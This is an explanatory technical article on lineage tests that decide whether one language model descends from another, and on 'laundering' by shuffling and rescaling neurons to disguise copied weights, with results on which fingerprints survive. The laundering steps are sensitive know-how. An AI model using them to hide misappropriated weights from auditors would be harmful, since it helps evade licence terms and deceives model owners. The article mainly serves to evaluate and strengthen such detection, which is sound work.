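# Disguising a model's descent from a parent model: laundering attacks on lineage tests

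## What a lineage test measures and what a launderer changes

A lineage test compares two AI models to decide whether one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. Such tests exist because downloading a copy of a large language model is much easier than training one from scratch, which takes a great deal of computing and data. Many developers publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) under licences that forbid commercial use or require attribution, and some people have presented lightly altered copies of these models as their own work. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, cite the case of Llama3-V, whose makers withdrew it in 2024 after public scrutiny and acknowledged that it derived from another team's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

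The parent model is the model whose weights or outputs somebody built on, and the suspect model is the model whose origin is in doubt. Laundering means deliberately changing a model so that a lineage test no longer links it to its parent. Whether laundering works depends on which part of the model the test compares.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its embedding matrix has one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the row for each input token. The model's width, $d$, is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta used in most of the experiments on lineage.

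These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the vector it received, so $x$ becomes $x + f(x)$. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because every part takes its input from this same vector and adds its output back to it, coordinate 17, for example, has to mean the same thing throughout the network. Whether many disguises work depends on this constraint.

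Attention moves information between tokens, and it uses four matrices. Q (query) and K (key) settle how much one token draws on another; V (value) and O (output) settle what it draws. With one row of $X$ per token, the definition in Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, comes to

$$\text{attention}(X)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(XW_Q^\top)(XW_K^\top)^\top\right)XW_V^\top W_O^\top .$$

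This leaves out the rotary position embedding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that word order matters. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, or neurons, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to width $d$. The common SwiGLU design uses three matrices, named up, gate and down. A normalization step comes before each part. This step is usually RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by its overall size and multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale. After the last block, an output matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token (the logits), and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

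A lineage test can look for signs of descent in a model's weights, in its activations (the internal signals that arise when it processes an input), or in its outputs. These can change independently to a surprising degree. For example, a function-preserving transformation changes the weights but leaves the outputs the same up to rounding error.

### Inheriting weights and imitating outputs

A weight descendant is a model that started from another model's weights, however much it changed afterwards. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) counts two models as related if their weights descend from a common ancestor, whether through fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) or merging in small trained updates. Two models that started from different random weights are unrelated, even if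 they have the same architecture, training data and outputs.

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. A student that began from fresh random weights is not a weight descendant of its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. The teacher's owner may well object anyway, but there are no inherited weights for a weight test to find.

A model's name is a poor guide to its descent. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on text from its larger R1 model, so the "Distill" refers to R1 but the weights descend from the Qwen model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) checks the weight descent by finding the best match for each internal coordinate in a candidate parent and measuring how often the two have the same index. The share was 1.000 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0.915 for its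 sibling Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and 0.002 for Qwen2-1.5B, from the previous generation.

Sibling models also look related, as the 0.915 shows, because they share a parent. Thakur and Khoury's own score is symmetric, so swapping the two models doesn't change it. It can establish common ancestry, but determining which model came first requires release dates or other records.

### Four kinds of fingerprint

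A fingerprint is whatever feature of a model the test extracts and compares. The crudest is a direct weight fingerprint, which compares the weights themselves, entry by entry. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one as a baseline, called PCS. It flattens all of a model's weight matrices into one long vector and takes the cosine similarity of the two models' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The score is sensitive to how it is computed. For WizardMath-7B, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, *REEF* reports a PCS of 0.025, which suggests no relation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aligned the corresponding parameters first and got 0.9996. The alignment is the most likely explanation for the gap, though the two papers may also differ in other details.

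An invariant weight fingerprint is also computed from the weights, but by design, certain function-preserving transformations do not change it. HuRef, the best-known example, multiplies weight matrices together so that reordering the neurons does not change the products, then compares those products. Three later tests, AWM, GhostSpec and SELF, rely on other invariants or on realigning the matrices. Both sorts of weight fingerprint need only the weights, so the verifier (whoever runs the test) never has to run the model.

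To check an activation fingerprint, the verifier runs both models on the same inputs and compares their internal signals. REEF, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is the standard example. The verifier may keep the inputs, called the probe set, secret. In practice this test requires as much access as a weight test, since a model's host rarely shows outsiders its hidden layers.

Behavioural fingerprinting uses only a model's outputs, so anyone with access to the model through a chat service or API can run these tests. LLMmap sends a model a set of chosen queries and identifies it from the replies. TRAP searches for an odd-looking string that makes one model give a preset answer, while other models answer more or less at random.

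A launderer can also make a lineage test harder without changing the model, by keeping the weights private and selling access. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an auditor in that setting as having only generated text and, sometimes, output probabilities. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a significant performance gap between tests that use the weights and tests that use only outputs, and attributes it to outputs being more random and less stable than parameters.

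Different kinds of fingerprint are vulnerable to different changes. A function-preserving transformation can destroy a direct weight fingerprint but doesn't affect a behavioural one, because the outputs stay the same. Light fine-tuning barely changes the weights, but Zeng and colleagues note that instruction tuning, or even just a new system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation), can disrupt a fingerprint taken from outputs.

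### Centered kernel alignment

For an activation fingerprint, the verifier runs $n$ probe inputs through the suspect model and records the activations of one layer, which gives a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d_1$ columns. The same procedure on the parent gives a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $d_2$ columns. The verifier cannot meaningfully compare the two column by column, because column 5 of one need not correspond to column 5 of the other, and the widths may differ.

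Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 for comparing neural networks in general, gets round this by comparing relations between inputs. The matrix $K = XX^\top$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and its entry $(i,j)$ measures how similarly the first model represents inputs $i$ and $j$. $L = YY^\top$ does the same for the second model. If both models treat the same inputs as alike, $K$ and $L$ resemble each other, and the measure puts a number on the resemblance:

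$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH).$$

Here $H = I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts averages, and HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is a standard measure of statistical dependence. Dividing by the square root puts the result between 0 and 1.

The formula is appealing for lineage testing because several disguises leave its value unchanged. A launderer who reorders or rotates the columns of $X$ multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $U$, which leaves $K$ unchanged because $(XU)(XU)^\top = XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Multiplying $X$ by a constant $c$ turns $K$ into $c^2K$, and the factor $c^2$ cancels between numerator and denominator.

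REEF uses CKA to compare two language models at layer 18, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA (a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions). Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with models derived from it, such as Code Llama, and with unrelated models, such as Mistral-7B and Baichuan-2-7B. The average CKA with Llama-2-7B was 0.9973 for the derived models and 0.2223 for the unrelated ones. With averages that far apart, the two groups seem hard to confuse.

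### From a score to a verdict

Whether a score of 0.6 suggests descent from the parent model depends on the scores of unrelated models. Those scores form the null distribution, which the verifier uses to set a threshold.

Thakur and Khoury score the reference model against $n$ models known to be independent and declare a suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them. If the suspect were also independent, its chance of beating all $n$ would be at most $1/(n+1)$. Eight independent models therefore give a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. The guarantee assumes that the $n$ models are interchangeable draws, so ten fine-tuned versions of one base model count as one. The test also requires both models to have the same width and depth, and for many shapes there may not be 99 independently trained models.

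A false positive links two unrelated models, which in practice means a false accusation of theft, and a false negative misses a real descendant. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (often just AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A perfect test scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. Since a false accusation is the worse error, researchers often also report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of descendants a test catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of unrelated pairs.

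The testbed that Zeng and colleagues built for AWM shows how this works with real models. It has 60 pairs of a base model and a known offspring, ten for each of six ways of altering a model:

- supervised fine-tuning
- continued pretraining, on up to 5.5 trillion tokens
- reinforcement learning
- pruning
- extension to images or audio
- "upcycling", the conversion of an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which routes each token to a few of several feed-forward blocks

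Against these stand 90 unrelated pairs, every possible pairing among ten independent models with 7 billion parameters and among ten with 13 billion.

The study's design limits what its results can support. As far as anyone knows, the developers of the 60 offspring models weren't hiding anything, so the testbed measures how well tests work after ordinary development. Zeng and colleagues tried deliberate manipulations separately. According to the paper's list, 30 of the 60 offspring come from Llama 2 models. The 90 unrelated pairs involve only 20 models, so the pairs are not independent. Because 1% of 90 is less than one pair, the strict criterion allows no false positives here.

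On this testbed, AWM reached an AUC of 1.0 and caught all 60 offspring at the strict criterion. HuRef had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 87%. REEF had an AUC of 0.778 and caught 30%.

Zeng and colleagues also report Z-scores, because a high raw score doesn't mean that a test separates related pairs from unrelated ones well. In their example, a test that gives 10 to related pairs and 0.1 to unrelated ones separates the two far better than a test that gives 90 and 40. A pair's Z-score is the distance between its raw score and the mean score of unrelated pairs, divided by the standard deviation of the unrelated pairs' scores. For Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, the Z-score was 355 with AWM, 44 with HuRef and 1.95 with REEF.

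Average Z-scores are an unreliable way to compare tests, however. Zeng and colleagues take absolute values, so a descendant that scores *below* the typical stranger still gets a positive score, and a few huge values can greatly raise the mean. In their results, PCS has an average Z-score of 57 against HuRef's 28, yet PCS has the lower AUC (0.860) and catches only 43% of offspring at the strict criterion.

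### When unrelated models look alike

REEF's Z-score for Vicuna is low, even though Vicuna's activations are nearly identical to its parent's, because REEF scores for unrelated models are often high and vary widely. Zeng and colleagues found that unrelated pairs had a mean REEF score of 42.47% among the 7-billion-parameter models and 47.44% among the 13-billion ones. Many pairs exceeded 80%, and some exceeded 95%. If Vicuna scored close to 100%, its Z-score of 1.95 implies that the unrelated scores have a standard deviation of around 28 percentage points. With AWM, the same unrelated pairs averaged 0.49% and 0.26%, and none scored above 1.5%.

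Tang and colleagues found two causes. The first is a flaw in the usual CKA formula when the activations have many more dimensions than there are probe inputs. They generated two independent matrices of random noise with $n=200$ rows and $d=8192$ columns and got a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so $K$ and $L$ are similar because both have large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and little anywhere else. For Gaussian noise, the expected CKA is about $d/(d+n)$, which here is 8192/8392, or 0.976. A corrected estimator, which among other things sets the diagonals to zero, reduced the score to 0.001. REEF uses 200 probes, so its scores are subject to this bias.

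The correction does not fix the method, because models with no shared lineage still score high. Tang and colleagues computed the corrected CKA on 200 TruthfulQA inputs for seven pretrained models, none descended from another, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.69. When they kept the seven architectures but replaced all the weights with random numbers, the mean fell to 0.46. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the shared transformer design, and training adds a good deal more. They suggest that this is probably because models that learn from similar text with similar objectives come to represent it in similar ways, though they do not claim to have proved it.

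No threshold fixes this completely, because even with the corrected measure, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

In their larger comparison, Tang and colleagues scored 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs and called a pair related at 0.5 or above, a cut-off they took over from earlier work including REEF. (PCS could not handle quantized models, so it faced 84 and 588.)

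| Test | Kind of fingerprint | Mean score, related pairs | Mean score, unrelated pairs | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | direct weight | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef | invariant weight | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | activation | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | activation | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | activation | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
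| TrFP | activation | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own test, compares how much each layer changes the signal. At this cut-off, REEF detects every descendant because it classifies every pair of models as related.

REEF's similarity score for unrelated models varies widely between papers: about 0.22 at layer 18 in Zhang and colleagues' original work, 0.42 to 0.47 in the AWM paper, and 0.73 in Tang and colleagues' paper. The pools of models differ, and Tang and colleagues' pool is newer. If convergence is the right explanation, the null distribution may be rising as developers train on more of the same data, and a threshold from 2024 would now be out of date. That is a guess, and differences in implementation could account for some of the gap, since Mistral-7B is among the unrelated models in both Zhang and colleagues' paper and Tang and colleagues' paper. The two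 later papers also each promote a rival test, which is a reason for some caution, but the noise calculation is arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

Setting a separate threshold for each family of models is a partial remedy, but it requires labelled pairs from each family. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) suggests this for a different test on image models, where unrelated pairs typically scored below 0.1 in one family and around 0.2 in another.

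A launderer benefits when a lineage test's null distribution, the scores it gives unrelated models, is high. If a test links nearly every model to every other, a high score for the suspect proves nothing about its descent, and its developer can point this out without having changed any weights.

### What laundering costs

If a lineage test is sound, a launderer has to change the model to evade it, which can make the model less capable. Utility cost is the capability lost through laundering, measured on a stated task. A function-preserving transformation has no utility cost apart from rounding error, while further training can have a large one. The choice of task matters because a model can keep its score on a mathematics benchmark while getting worse at other tasks.

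The other price is computing. The compute ratio sets it against the alternative of doing the work honestly:

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{\text{compute spent on laundering}}{\text{compute to train a comparable model from scratch}}.$$

Near 0, laundering is almost free. At 1 the launderer has saved no computing, though perhaps some data and know-how.

Zhang and colleagues give figures that show the scale, for developers who were not trying to hide anything. Llemma-7B, a mathematics model that descends from Llama-2-7B, received 700 billion tokens of further training, and Llama 2's original pretraining took 2 trillion. Both models are the same size, so a token costs about the same in each case and the ratio is roughly 0.7/2, or 0.35. Code Llama's 500 billion tokens give 0.25, and took 25,000 hours of GPU time. (When the sizes differ, multiplying tokens by parameters gives a fair first estimate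 of the compute.)

The cost of laundering is compared with the cost of training a model of comparable quality, so laundering that damages the model raises the ratio of the first cost to the second. If laundering leaves a model with 7 billion parameters no better than one with 3 billion, the right denominator is the cost of training the smaller model. The ratio then more than doubles, even though the launderer has spent no more.

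## Shuffling neurons and rescaling weights inside a layer

The easiest disguises reorder or rescale a model's weights without changing what the model computes. This is possible in the feed-forward part of each block because its hidden units have no fixed order and, in many designs, no fixed scale. A launderer can do it in one pass over the weights, without data or training.

### Reordering the hidden units

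A plain feed-forward block has two weight matrices, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. Each hidden unit's incoming weights are a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, and its outgoing weights are a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. For a residual-stream vector $x$, the output is $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately.

To shuffle the units, a launderer uses a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $PW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $W_{\text{out}}P^\top$. Since $\sigma$ treats every unit alike, shuffling before it or after it gives the same result, and $P^\top$ then undoes $P$:

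$$W_{\text{out}}P^\top\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x)=W_{\text{out}}P^\top P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

This example has three hidden units, a residual stream of width 2, and a ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

$$W_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\-1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

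The units receive 3, 2 and 1, and the output is $(5,-1)$. Now move the third unit to the front:

$$W'_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The units receive 1, 3 and 2, and the output is still $(5,-1)$. Yet the cosine similarity between the old twelve weights and the new twelve is $3/23$, about 0.13.

Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the feed-forward units alone lowered PCS, the direct weight fingerprint, to 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling inside the attention part lowered it to 0.56 and 0.78, respectively. The score stays higher because the embedding matrix and everything else outside the shuffled part remain in place, and at their cut-off of 0.5 the Qwen copy would still count as a relative. HuRef, whose products cancel the shuffle, stayed at 1.0000. The activation fingerprints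 all stayed above 0.996, as expected, because the shuffle doesn't change what each block adds to the residual stream.

### Rescaling the hidden units

Rescaling multiplies each unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. With the factors on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $DW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $W_{\text{out}}D^{-1}$. In the example, factors of 4, 1 and ½ give the units inputs of 12, 2 and 0.5. Dividing the outgoing weights by these factors keeps the output at $(5,-1)$.

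Rescaling by a factor $c$ works only if the activation function satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$. ReLU does for every positive $c$. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, does not. GELU(1) is 0.841, so exact scaling would make GELU(2) 1.683, but it is 1.954. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear changes can pass through each activation function. ReLU allows any shuffle combined with positive factors, and the sigmoid allows only shuffles. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), GELU also allows only shuffles.

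Most current language models use the gated SwiGLU design instead, which computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is another smooth activation function. As *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, rescaling the gate matrix changes the output, because SiLU does not let factors through. The up branch, however, has no activation function at all. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that a factor on a unit's up weights cancels exactly against its inverse on the down weights if the gate stays fixed. By the argument in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the factor can even be negative. A shuffle has to move the gate and up rows together, along with the matching down columns. Koike-Akino (2026),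 in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, writes the combined change as

$$W'_{\text{gate}}=PW_{\text{gate}},\qquad W'_{\text{up}}=DPW_{\text{up}},\qquad W'_{\text{down}}=W_{\text{down}}P^{-1}D^{-1}.$$

An attacker can both shuffle neurons and rescale weights in the feed-forward layers of a SwiGLU model, but can only shuffle neurons in those of a GELU model like GPT-2. An attacker can also rescale the weights in attention heads without changing the output. Kim notes that a head's query weights can be multiplied by a factor if its key weights are divided by it, that the same works for value and output weights, and that rotary position embedding doesn't interfere.

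These identities hold in exact arithmetic, but computers store weights with 16 or 32 bits, so rescaling can introduce rounding errors. Koike-Akino, who rearranges weights to make model files compress better, avoids this by restricting the scaling factors to powers of two. These change only a stored number's exponent, not its digits (barring overflow). On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the rearranged weights gave exactly zero error on every sampled output.

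### Finding the correspondence again

A shuffle hides which neuron is which, but every neuron's weights are still in the file. A feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden neurons, which can be ordered in roughly $10^{39{,}700}$ ways, too many for a verifier to try. The verifier can instead score how well each neuron in one model matches each neuron in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

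Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues built a procedure for matching neurons between two networks in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), to merge separately trained networks rather than to test descent. The procedure needs no data. It picks a layer, finds the best pairing of that layer's neurons while holding the order of all the other layers fixed, and moves on to another layer until nothing improves.

In the three-neuron example, the shuffled weights have a dot product of 3 with the originals. Restoring the correct order raises it to 23, and the next best of the six possible orders gives 19. Fine-tuning changes each neuron a little but usually leaves it much closer to the parent neuron it came from than to any other, so the two can still be matched. Two independently trained networks have no true pairing, and their weights should stay far apart even under the best matching.

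### The centered residual signature

Thakur and Khoury avoid the search by computing something that shuffling and rescaling cannot change. For each block they multiply the two feed-forward matrices into the branch product

$$M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}.$$

It has $d$ rows and $d$ columns whatever the number of hidden units, and it ignores the activation function, so it is not what the block computes. Its use is that the disguise cancels inside it. If a launderer shuffles and then rescales, the new matrices are $DPW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}P^\top D^{-1}$, and

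$$M'=W_{\text{out}}P^\top D^{-1}DPW_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}P^\top PW_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}=M.$$

In the example, the original, shuffled and rescaled matrices all give $M=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&-3\end{pmatrix}$. For SwiGLU layers the product is $W_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$, and the same factors cancel. The $D^{-1}$ would not cancel in $W_{\text{down}}W_{\text{gate}}$, because the gate matrix is not multiplied by $D$.

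The branch product can't serve as a fingerprint as it stands. Hyunwoo Park found in *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026) that in trained networks with residual connections, the product of a correctly matched pair of matrices has unusually large numbers on its diagonal. He used this to reassemble a 48-block network from its 97 loose layers. Thakur and Khoury saw the same pattern in six families of language model. They also trained two 24-layer networks to similar loss, one with residual connections and one without. The pattern identified the correct pairs 100% of the time in the network with residual connections and 3% of the time, about chance, in the other. Independent models share the pattern, so it isn't evidence of descent. A lineage test that used it alone got an AUROC of 0.417, a little worse than guessing.

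So they subtract it. The shared part lies along the identity matrix $I$, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal) measures how much of it there is:

$$R=M-\frac{\text{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,\qquad \phi=\frac{\text{vec}(R)}{\lVert \text{vec}(R)\rVert}.$$

The vec operation turns the matrix into one long vector, and the division gives it length 1. In the example the trace is $-2$, so the subtraction adds 1 to each diagonal entry, and $R=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$. On small GPT-2 models, removing the identity part reduced the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

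Each block now has a signature $\phi$, and the verifier compares every block of one model with every block of the other by cosine similarity. A weighting reduces the influence of blocks whose diagonal pattern is weak, since their signatures are less reliable. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs up the blocks, which matters if a launderer has changed their order. This is a matching of a few dozen blocks, not of thousands of neurons. The lineage score is the average similarity over the $L$ pairs:

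$$\mathcal L(A,B)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\langle\phi^A_\ell,\phi^B_{\pi(\ell)}\rangle,$$

where $\pi(\ell)$ is the partner of block $\ell$. A model scores 1 against itself and an unrelated model scores near 0, and the highest score in the null distribution serves as the threshold.

### The laundering experiment

Thakur and Khoury tested this on two sets of models that they had trained themselves, so they knew each model's ancestry. The first set contains small feed-forward networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with 16 blocks and a width of 48, trained on artificial regression tasks. From each of two root models they made 15 descendants, three each by fine-tuning on the same task, fine-tuning on a new one, adding noise, pruning and quantizing. This gives 30 related pairs. The set also has 22 unrelated pairs, 16 with independently trained networks and 6 with distilled students.

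The second set consists of GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters, six blocks and a width of 384, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. There are eight roots, three of which were held out for the final test. Each root has seven descendants: one trained for another epoch, one with a merged low-rank update, three pruned to different levels and two quantized to different levels. The final test has 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs. Before any laundering, descendants scored at least 0.855 and unrelated models at most 0.004.

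They then disguised the MLPs in five ways: a random shuffle, mild rescaling (factors between 0.5 and 2), strong rescaling (0.1 to 10), a shuffle with rescaling, and a shuffle with rescaling followed by five epochs of fine-tuning. They only shuffled the GPT-2 models, because rescaling neurons changes the outputs of a network that uses GELU. They required every disguised model's outputs to change by at most $10^{-4}$.

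Besides the signature and Re-Basin (extended to also undo rescaling), they ran three simpler tests. Weight cosine compares the weights directly. Aligned Frobenius distance matches up the blocks, but not the neurons inside them, and measures the distance between their weights. Singular-value distance compares the matrices' singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

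Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, followed by the margin in brackets. The margin is the difference between the mean scores of related and unrelated pairs, divided by their typical standard deviation. Thakur and Khoury take a margin above 3 to mean that the two groups do not overlap. For Re-Basin without laundering, they report at most the margin, not the AUROC.

| Models and disguise | Signature | Re-Basin | Aligned Frobenius | Singular values | Weight cosine |
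|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, none | 1.0 (+53.0) | (+48.2) | 1.0 (+72.0) | 1.0 (+7.9) | 1.0 (+76.3) |
| MLP, shuffle | 1.0 (+53.0) | 1.0 (+48.2) | 0.50 (−0.1) | 1.0 (+7.9) | 0.86 (+2.1) |
| MLP, mild rescaling | 1.0 (+53.0) | 1.0 (+48.2) | 1.0 (+72.0) | 0.0 (−5.2) | 1.0 (+76.3) |
| MLP, strong rescaling | 1.0 (+53.0) | 1.0 (+48.2) | 0.0 (−4.8) | 0.0 (−5.2) | 1.0 (+76.3) |
| MLP, shuffle and rescaling | 1.0 (+53.0) | 1.0 (+48.2) | 0.0 (−4.8) | 0.0 (−5.2) | 0.80 (+1.8) |
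| MLP, both, then fine-tuning | 1.0 (+49.1) | 1.0 (+45.0) | 0.0 (−4.8) | 0.0 (−5.2) | 0.80 (+1.8) |
| GPT-2, none | 1.0 (+31.0) | not reported | 1.0 (+3.9) | 0.73 (+0.4) | 1.0 (+30.7) |
| GPT-2, shuffle | 1.0 (+31.0) | 1.0 (+29.5) | 1.0 (+3.9) | 0.76 (+0.4) | 1.0 (+0.8) |

The signature and Re-Basin separate descendants from unrelated models perfectly in every condition. Shuffling most clearly weakens weight cosine, whose margin falls from +76 to +2 on the MLPs and from +31 to less than 1 on GPT-2. Weight cosine still ranks all the GPT-2 descendants above the unrelated models, but its raw scores fall by 97%, so a verifier using a threshold set on ordinary models would miss the descendants.

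The overall pattern in Thakur and Khoury's results agrees with the algebra, but the exact figures deserve less trust. They describe the margin of aligned Frobenius distance as collapsing from +72 to +3.9, but +72 is the margin for the MLPs and +3.9 is the margin for GPT-2, where it was also +3.9 before the shuffle. Weight cosine has a margin of exactly +76.3 with no rescaling, mild rescaling and strong rescaling. This is odd if the cosine is computed over one long vector of weights, because factors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 should reduce it to about 0.65. It makes sense if the cosine compares one neuron's weights at a time, because a positive factor doesn't change a vector's direction. The aligned Frobenius margin also doesn't change under mild rescaling, though the distances must have.

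The signature took 5 milliseconds per GPT-2 pair, compared with 25 for aligned Frobenius distance, 50 for weight cosine, 388 for Re-Basin and 1,438 for singular-value distance. The third of a second saved over Re-Basin hardly matters for a single accusation, but screening a collection of 100,000 such pairs would take about eight and a half minutes with the signature and almost eleven hours with Re-Basin. On the MLPs, the signature took 0.4 milliseconds and Re-Basin took 0.8.

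### Copies that rank below strangers

An AUROC of 0.0 means that every disguised descendant scored lower than every unrelated model, whereas random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

Two unrelated weight vectors of the same length are nearly perpendicular, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length. A shuffled copy is about equally far from its parent, which is why the table shows 0.50, the chance level. Mild rescaling on its own moves a copy only about 0.4 lengths, so it still looks related. Strong rescaling moves it about 2.7 lengths, roughly twice the distance of an unrelated model. Comparing singular values is less robust to rescaling because independent networks of the same design, trained on the same task, tend to have similar ones. Even mild rescaling then makes the copy's singular values differ more from the parent's than an independent network's do.

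An extremely low score gives a verifier a reason to look closer, because independent training doesn't normally produce a model much further away than all the other independent models. The score doesn't identify the parent, though, since the rescaled copy is far from every other model too. The verifier can undo the scaling. Kim describes a balancing step that rescales each pair of matrices until both have the same overall size, which gives the same result whatever factor somebody applied before. In eight public models Kim examined, balancing took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Those factors are for whole projections, and single neurons presumably vary more, but a layer that needed factors near 10 would look very suspicious.

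The upside-down ranking also turns up in Thakur and Khoury's test on public models, where they shuffled the feed-forward units of an instruction-tuned descendant in four families. Weight cosine fell by 0.993 for Llama 2, 0.949 for Llama 3, 0.934 for Mistral and 0.948 for Qwen2.5, in each case over 93% of its signal, while the signature moved by less than $10^{-7}$. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the shuffled Llama 2 chat model must have scored 0.007 or less against its parent. OpenLLaMA, which is independent of Llama 2, scored 0.089. (These drops are larger than the ones Tang and colleagues measured, probably because this cosine covers only the layers that were open to the shuffle.)

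### What it costs, and how far the evidence goes

Like any function-preserving transformation, shuffling and rescaling reduce utility only through rounding error, and they take almost no compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens took about $8\times10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Rescaling every feed-forward unit in its 32 blocks takes about $3\times10^{9}$ multiplications, a compute ratio of around $3\times10^{-14}$.

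Strong rescaling can make a model harder to train or compress, even though its outputs stay the same. Kim shows that if one matrix of a pair is multiplied by a factor $c$ and the other is divided by it, a step of plain gradient descent changes their product differently than it would have before. The contribution from updating one matrix grows by a factor of $c^2$ and the other shrinks by the same factor, so with $c=10$ the ratio between them changes by a factor of 10,000. Later training may therefore go worse than it would have on the original model. In one of Kim's compression tests, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions, but pruning attention heads by the size of their gradients left one with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%.

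Thakur and Khoury report rescaling results only for regression networks of width 48. For large language models they tested shuffling but not rescaling, so their claim that the signature survives rescaling there depends on the algebra, which is short and easy to check. *FNF* (2026) shuffled and then rescaled four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, including Vicuna and Qwen2.5-7B, and its activation fingerprint still linked the copies to their originals.

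The signature requires two models of the same depth and width, and it is not immune to every function-preserving transformation. Rotating the whole residual stream would change it, although in standard models that rotation also changes the outputs.

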